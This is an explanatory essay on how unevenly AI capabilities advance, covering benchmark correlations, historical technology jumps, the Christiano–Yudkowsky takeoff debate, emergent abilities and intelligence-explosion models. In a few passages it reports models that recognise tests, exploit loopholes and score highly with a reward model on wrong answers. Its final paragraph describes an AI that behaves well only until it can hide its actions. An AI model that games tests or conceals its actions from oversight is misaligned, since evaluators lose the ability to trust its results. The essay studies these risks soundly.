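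The evidence so far supports premise 2, but the last row of the table fits it less well. A model trained on chat, with no correct answers provided, did about as well in mathematics as one trained on checked answers. Checking helped a little on the hardest competition problems, where the model trained on checked answers scored 14% and the other scored 12%. So mathematics can't be ahead only because its answers are easy to check. Checking may matter more in the much longer training runs of leading labs, where a model has more time to learn to produce wrong answers that a reward model scores highly. In these short runs, most of the gain in mathematics came within the first 1,000 prompts, which suggests that training mainly brought out ability the model already had.

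Training on other kinds of problems can also improve a model's mathematics. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a model only on logic puzzles after its initial training. The share of hard competition mathematics problems it could solve when allowed repeated attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

### One factor behind most scores

The case against premise 3 comes from comparing many models on many benchmarks. If the models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number per model, the common factor, explains much of the variation in scores. When every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, the share it explains is:

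share explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 15 tests with a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. If the tests were unrelated, it would be 7%.

A correlation of 0.73 is realistic. Epoch AI found it as the median across its benchmarks, using the models' ranks. The median was 0.79 for two tests in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for tests from different categories. Other analyses also found a strong common factor:

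- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. In human intelligence tests, the usual figure is 40 to 60%.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half, on a broader set of benchmarks created since 2023.

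*One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a dissenting study that found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, though the study used a rule that tends to keep too many factors.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) tested for specialisation more directly, using this formula:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty + p·f)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. The term p·f is positive when the features of a question (f) suit a model's strengths (p), and zero for a model with no speciality. In a mixed group of cheap and expensive models, differences in general ability mattered much more than this term, although specialisation can still matter when choosing among the leading models.

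Part of the common factor comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. Ten-year-olds beat six-year-olds at both reading and arithmetic, so the two skills are highly correlated across a school even if they have little to do with each other. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for the number of parameters, and that it disappeared in a statistical model that treated parameter count separately.

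Krakauer also reports that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released in the year to March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models, and random scores for four models on four tests would typically give a share of about 60%. The drop is therefore very weak evidence that abilities are becoming less correlated.

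A more basic problem is that a strong common factor is compatible with very uneven abilities. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Mathematics | Research judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 20% | 10% |
| 2025 | 50% | 15% |
| 2026 | 80% | 20% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and one factor explains all the variation. Yet mathematics improved six times as fast as judgment, and the gap between them grew from 10 points to 60. Factor analysis can't detect this because it first standardizes every test, which removes differences in level and pace. High correlations show that models have similar profiles, but those profiles could all be uneven in the same way.

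### What remains after removing the common factor

After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a second factor, of borderline statistical significance, in the small differences that remained between models. Models scored high on this factor if they were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. That fits Anthropic's focus on agents that write software.

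The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's score in a subject with its general score. Claude models have consistently scored higher in software engineering than in general. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general scores. These comparisons are relative to other language models, so they can't reveal a weakness that all models share.

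*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) found that models' ability in most subjects was close to their general ability, but differed substantially from it in a smaller group. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) likewise found one general factor, which did not fully explain the links between tests with similar content, such as mathematics.

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that models specialise much more than average scores suggest, because different models get different questions right. It compares the best single model with an ideal selector that picks the best answer from repeated attempts by 21 models. Some of the selector's advantage must be luck. For example, if two identical models each have an independent 50% chance of getting a question right, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them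 does.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs all performance, so developers can only raise all abilities together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. The training experiments suggest something in between, since rewarding models for mathematics also improved their programming but did almost nothing for their instruction following. Premise 3 therefore survives in a weaker form, in which improving one ability improves others by unequal amounts.

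### How well scores track abilities

Premise 4 is weak for many individual tests. Besides leaked test questions, Kearns lists mistakes in answer keys and scores that shift drastically when someone changes the names in an arithmetic problem. *One Capability or Many?* cites a review in which only 53% of the benchmark papers gave any evidence that their test measured the intended ability.

A careful test of the right subject can still miss what users need. The coding company Cognition finds that models struggle to infer what a user wants and to respect unstated constraints, and that most coding benchmarks don't capture this. Its test *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks and stricter standards than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the old version to 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. The gap between them grew from 7 to 19 percentage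 points, although both versions measure programming.

"Fastest" also has no clear meaning without a common unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. As with machine translation, which ability advances fastest can depend on whether one counts points gained or errors removed. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't work well for tasks that need judgment.

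### Which predictions have held

The argument makes several predictions, but mostly in hindsight, so successes count for less than if someone had written them down beforehand.

**Abilities whose results are easy to check should advance faster than judgment.** This has mostly held, since METR found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. But "programming" is too broad a category to predict well, because OpenAI's agents still failed most of their tasks that involved writing the code that runs trained models.

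**Developers with different priorities should produce models with different strengths.** This has held, though the differences are modest. According to Kaliaperumal, in mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 led at editing large codebases, GPT-5.6 Sol at command-line work and Claude Opus 5 at unfamiliar puzzles. But across 14 benchmarks, the best single model averaged 97.6% of the top score on each.

The prediction that specialised models would keep their lead in their own subject failed in education. *ELBench* (2026) tested two models with extra training for teaching, and neither led in either of its education modules. Within months of the specialised models' release, general models had matched or beaten their education scores through ordinary updates. Much teaching material is public, so general models may already have learned what the extra training was supposed to add.

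**When developers heavily target a test, their gains should carry over only partly to other tests.** Opus 5's results fit this expectation. It scored 30.2% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record of 7.8%, but was statistically tied with two other models on Witness, a separate puzzle test. Kaliaperumal thinks these results are consistent with training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3.

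**A lagging ability should improve faster once developers can check it easily.** This prediction would be the best test of the argument because it concerns a change, not just a continued gap. Research judgment would be a good ability to test. If someone finds a reliable automatic way to grade research plans and models still improve no faster at writing them, easy checking probably matters less than claimed.

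## Sudden jumps and what they mean for risk

If AI systems began to improve quickly at something they do poorly, such as research judgment, the people responsible for AI safety would need to know how suddenly the systems could become good at it. The histories of other technologies give a rough idea of how often sudden jumps happen.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 historical trends, such as the heights of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each new data point, the researchers calculated how many years early it had arrived. Suppose a technology had reached 600 units and was gaining 2 units a year, and five years later a new version reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

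The researchers counted every jump of at least ten years and called jumps of a hundred years or more "large". Many old records are patchy, so they also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

| | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump | 20 |
| Trends with a large, robust jump | 12 |
| Jumps of any kind | 88 |
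| Large, robust jumps | 14 |
| Events that caused the large, robust jumps | 10 |

On average, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. This figure is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) looked at what the jumps had in common. The ten events include the first nuclear weapons, two telegraph cables under the Atlantic, and the Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. Such features are useful but seldom the main thing people are trying to improve. The Great Eastern, for example, ran at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released over 2,000 times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but it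 isn't clear that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That happened in 1919, and sixteen years of improvements in speed showed up in the record at once, making the crossing about four times as fast as by liner. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way needs a speed of around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first successful one had to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted this.

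Jumps also tended to coincide with changes of pace. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, people who have just seen a jump should expect further fast progress.

Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress is awkward for a field as fast as AI. For a program that doubles in speed every year, a hundred-year jump would be a speedup of about 10³⁰. Even the large CPLEX release of 1998 equaled only about four years of the solver's usual progress. The survey's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps either, but a three-year jump in a dangerous ability could still leave too little time to respond. By contrast, the fall in the matrix multiplication exponent in October 2026 equaled centuries of earlier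 progress but made no practical program faster.

### Gradual competition or a few decisive insights

The argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky over AlphaGo was part of a wider dispute about whether AI will make jumps that matter. That dispute continues an older one between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the two debated in 2008, and Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution.

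Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. That one would already be very valuable, so companies will build it as soon as they can, and AI should have large effects on the world before it has overwhelming ones. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

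Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but doubts that they will have much effect. He thinks a system can contain 95% of the necessary technology and have far less than a tenth of the impact. His example is chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who have nothing like a tenth of our influence on the world. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky answers that the example still proves a small change in design can bring a very wide range of new abilities.

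Yudkowsky also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons sets off the next. A tiny change in the size of each generation relative to the last can determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. Over 10,000 generations, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows about 22,000-fold if the factor is 1.001.

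The speedup histories fit Christiano's view best where many people spent years improving a measured quantity, as in chess. AlphaGo also fits if he is right that few people had invested in Go. Commercial solvers fit his view less well, because competing companies left published ideas unused for years. Yudkowsky's view fits single problem instances and textbook problem classes better, because one idea often turned a hopeless problem into an easy one. The transformer partly supports his view, although much of its advantage appeared only as training runs grew.

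So Christiano seems to be right about averages over many tasks, and Yudkowsky about some individual tasks. Individual tasks matter for safety because some dangers would come from a single ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks.

The two also made a public bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, and Yudkowsky won the bet. Christiano had written that losing might raise his estimate of the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. But he had also written that the bet would provide little evidence about crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving.

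AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) may not have marked a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and five happened to be just enough for gold.

### How steady improvement produces abrupt results

Steady improvement can also lead to sudden success on long tasks. Suppose that every step of a task has to succeed, and that each has the same chance of success, independent of the others. The chance of finishing the task is the chance per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

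| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

If every step of a task must succeed and steps fail independently, increasing the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 5-step task from 59% to 95%. For a 20-step task the chance rises from 12% to 82%, and for a 100-step task it rises from almost zero to 37%.

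The same improvement looks much steadier when measured by task length. The number of steps at which the system succeeds half the time goes from about 7 to 14 to 69, roughly in proportion to the fall in the error rate. A time horizon can therefore follow a smooth trend while success on a particular long task rises sharply.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, and an agent can sometimes repair its mistakes. If it succeeds at 90% of steps and learns to catch and fix half of its errors, its effective success rate rises to 95%, and its chance of completing a 20-step task roughly triples. So an agent could suddenly manage much longer tasks just by getting better at checking its own work.

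Other tasks need several abilities and can't be done reliably until the slowest to develop is good enough. In the Atlantic crossing, that ability was range. Suppose a task needs three abilities, and two of them already work 95% of the time. If the third goes from 1% to 5% to 80% over three versions of a model, success on the whole task goes from 0.9% to 4.5% to 72%. Someone who tracked only the two strong abilities would have had no warning of the jump.

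### Whether emergent abilities are an artefact of the measure

Researchers call an ability emergent if small language models lack it and larger ones have it, especially if it appears suddenly and at a size nobody predicted. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the models.

Addition is the researchers' clearest example. To get a five-digit answer fully right, a model has to succeed five times, once for each digit. As accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers gave credit for individual digits, the improvement was gradual and predictable. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a score that rises steadily with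 the logarithm of a model's size, while the pass-or-fail result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score reaches the pass mark.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that larger models are more than the sum of their parts. This is reassuring about prediction, since a smooth measure may reveal an ability before it becomes useful. But the consequences may still be sudden, because some tasks require every part to be right. An answer to an addition problem is wrong if one digit is wrong, and a program written to break into a computer may fail because of one wrong character.

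Later experiments found jumps that smoother measures don't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on multiple-choice exams at many points during training. It measured both how often the models answered correctly and how much probability they gave to the correct answer. Both began to improve only after the model's loss in predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level.

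In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that chance plays a large part in sudden jumps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each network size, they trained hundreds of copies that differed only in their random starting point. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error instead of counting exact answers.

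The share of successful copies rose gradually as the networks grew, with one real threshold at three layers, where successful copies suddenly appeared. But most copies didn't succeed until the networks were larger still, so someone who trained only one network of each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

This matters because companies can't afford to train hundreds of copies of a leading model. Suppose 30% of training runs produce an ability at one size and 70% do at the next. A company that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of finding the ability only in the larger one, even though the probability of producing it rose by only 40 percentage points.

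In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models for the cause. They studied ten copies of each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using versions saved throughout training. On a task that required repeating a pattern, every copy of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some of the smaller copies never did. The skill appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, though earlier on average in larger models.

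The sudden improvement appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. Baherwani and colleagues copied up to 16 of these attention patterns from a version of the model saved just after a jump into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning where to attend had been the bottleneck.

These experiments used small models and simple tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a broader analysis of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Both findings can be true because an average over many questions can hide abrupt changes, as it does for solvers. Smooth progress on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that none of the abilities it tests will appear suddenly.

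### When AI speeds up AI research

AI progress could also become abrupt if AI systems sped up the research that improves them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model in which early systems help researchers a little and later ones do most of the research, so the last stages take much less time than the first. But ideas get harder to find, so progress might slow down instead.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines when such a loop would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Its model divides AI research into many tasks, and defines capability as the share of those tasks that AI can do at all and efficiency as how much work AI does per unit of computation on the tasks it can do.

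Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough for research to speed up sharply. Suppose, as a simplified case, that AI can do 90% of research tasks and becomes infinitely fast at them. The human researchers can all move to the remaining 10%, but if extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, research becomes at most ten times faster. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour stays the same.

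Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return. The efficiency return is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return is how many times the limit set by the human-only tasks doubles, like the tenfold limit in the example. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are greater than 1, so the smaller return decides the outcome. They are calculated from observed trends:

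efficiency return = e / g

capability return = (k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

The growth rates are yearly and on a natural logarithmic scale:

- g is growth in research effort, 0.86, based on staff numbers at leading labs (about 2.4-fold a year).
- e is growth in efficiency, 0.92 (about 2.5-fold a year).
- h is growth in METR's time horizon, 1.93 (a doubling every 131 days).
- s is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software, 0.46.
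- k describes how work is spread over short and long tasks. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.
- σ is how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another, 0.61, where 0 means not at all.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for these inputs:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
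| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The median capability return in the simulations was also well below the main estimate, at 2.01. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none kept accelerating, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

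Earlier models assume that AI has already automated all of AI research, so they need only the efficiency condition. Their conclusions depend on which field supplies the data. Among the estimates that Tadepalli collects, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a return of 0.83 for computer chess, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) found 1.89 for language models. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research, not counting duplicated work, multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(return − 1):

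| Source of the estimate | Return | Range | Rate of progress after each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 11% slower |
| Tadepalli's main estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 5% faster |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 85% faster |

If AI did all the research, progress would still slow down under the chess estimate, but it would accelerate dramatically under the language model estimate. Tadepalli's own estimate is so close to 1 that cumulative research would have to double about 14 times before the rate of progress doubled. An explosion, as defined, can therefore start very slowly.

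The figure of 1.07 may be too high. Much of the past gain in training efficiency seems to have come from methods that work better in larger training runs, and with a fixed number of chips those runs would stop growing. Tadepalli's most important source avoids this problem because it measures the computation needed to run models, but the other three sources behind the efficiency figure are about training.

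The estimate of the capability return could also be too high. It assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but the success of OpenAI's agents depended more on the kind of task than on its length. If AI remains unable to do tasks that need judgment, even short ones, capability could be the bottleneck after all. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a shortage of them could hold research back even if both returns were well above 1.

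### How much warning tests and trends give

A model's test results in one domain help predict its results in another, but not well enough to replace a direct test. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between models' ranks on tests from different categories, so one ranking accounts for about 46% of the variation in the other. If a new model is much better at programming, evaluators have good reason to suspect that it is also better at dangerous tasks, but they can't tell from the programming score whether it has crossed a particular threshold.

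Direct tests can miss dangerous abilities too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That was sensible, since waiting for clear proof of danger could mean waiting too long.

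Evaluators may also get little warning of a jump if they measure only complete tasks. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps has a 74% chance of failing all 50 attempts at a 100-step task. At 99% per step, it would succeed in more than a third of attempts on average. Testing the steps separately would reveal the improvement much earlier, if evaluators know which steps matter.

Trends in time horizons give some warning, but it is hard to say how much. Suppose a dangerous task takes a skilled person 40 hours. At Tadepalli's doubling time of 131 days, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours would grow to 40 hours in about seven and a half months. But METR's estimate for that model is so uncertain that there could be about a year of warning, or none. An attacker who can keep trying may also need only a success rate well below the 50% used to define a horizon.

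Economic growth is probably a worse warning sign. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that steady progress in AI may have little effect on world output until shortly before AI transforms it. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows by 3% a year. Total output grows by 75% over the first four years and by 145% in the fifth. AI grew at a constant rate throughout, but output doubled within a year before it had doubled over any complete four-year period, so the outcome fails Christiano's test. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the AI Impacts survey, argues that AI might even take over before economic growth speeds up.

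Gradual progress would give people more time to react, but *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* describes it as only probably safer, because AI would cause massive economic and technological changes before it surpassed people. Those changes could make it harder to respond carefully.

Weak spots limit some dangers more reliably than others. In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that AI can't do hold back AI research as a whole. But a criminal can choose a crime that suits an AI system's strengths and do the remaining steps by hand or with other software. Developers also look for weak spots and train models to overcome them, so a limit on one model may not apply to the next.

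Yudkowsky argues that an AI might behave well only because it can't fully hide what it does. If it could hide 95% of its actions, it would still expect to get caught, so it might behave well. Once it could hide everything, it would no longer have that reason, so a small gain in ability could abruptly change its behaviour.
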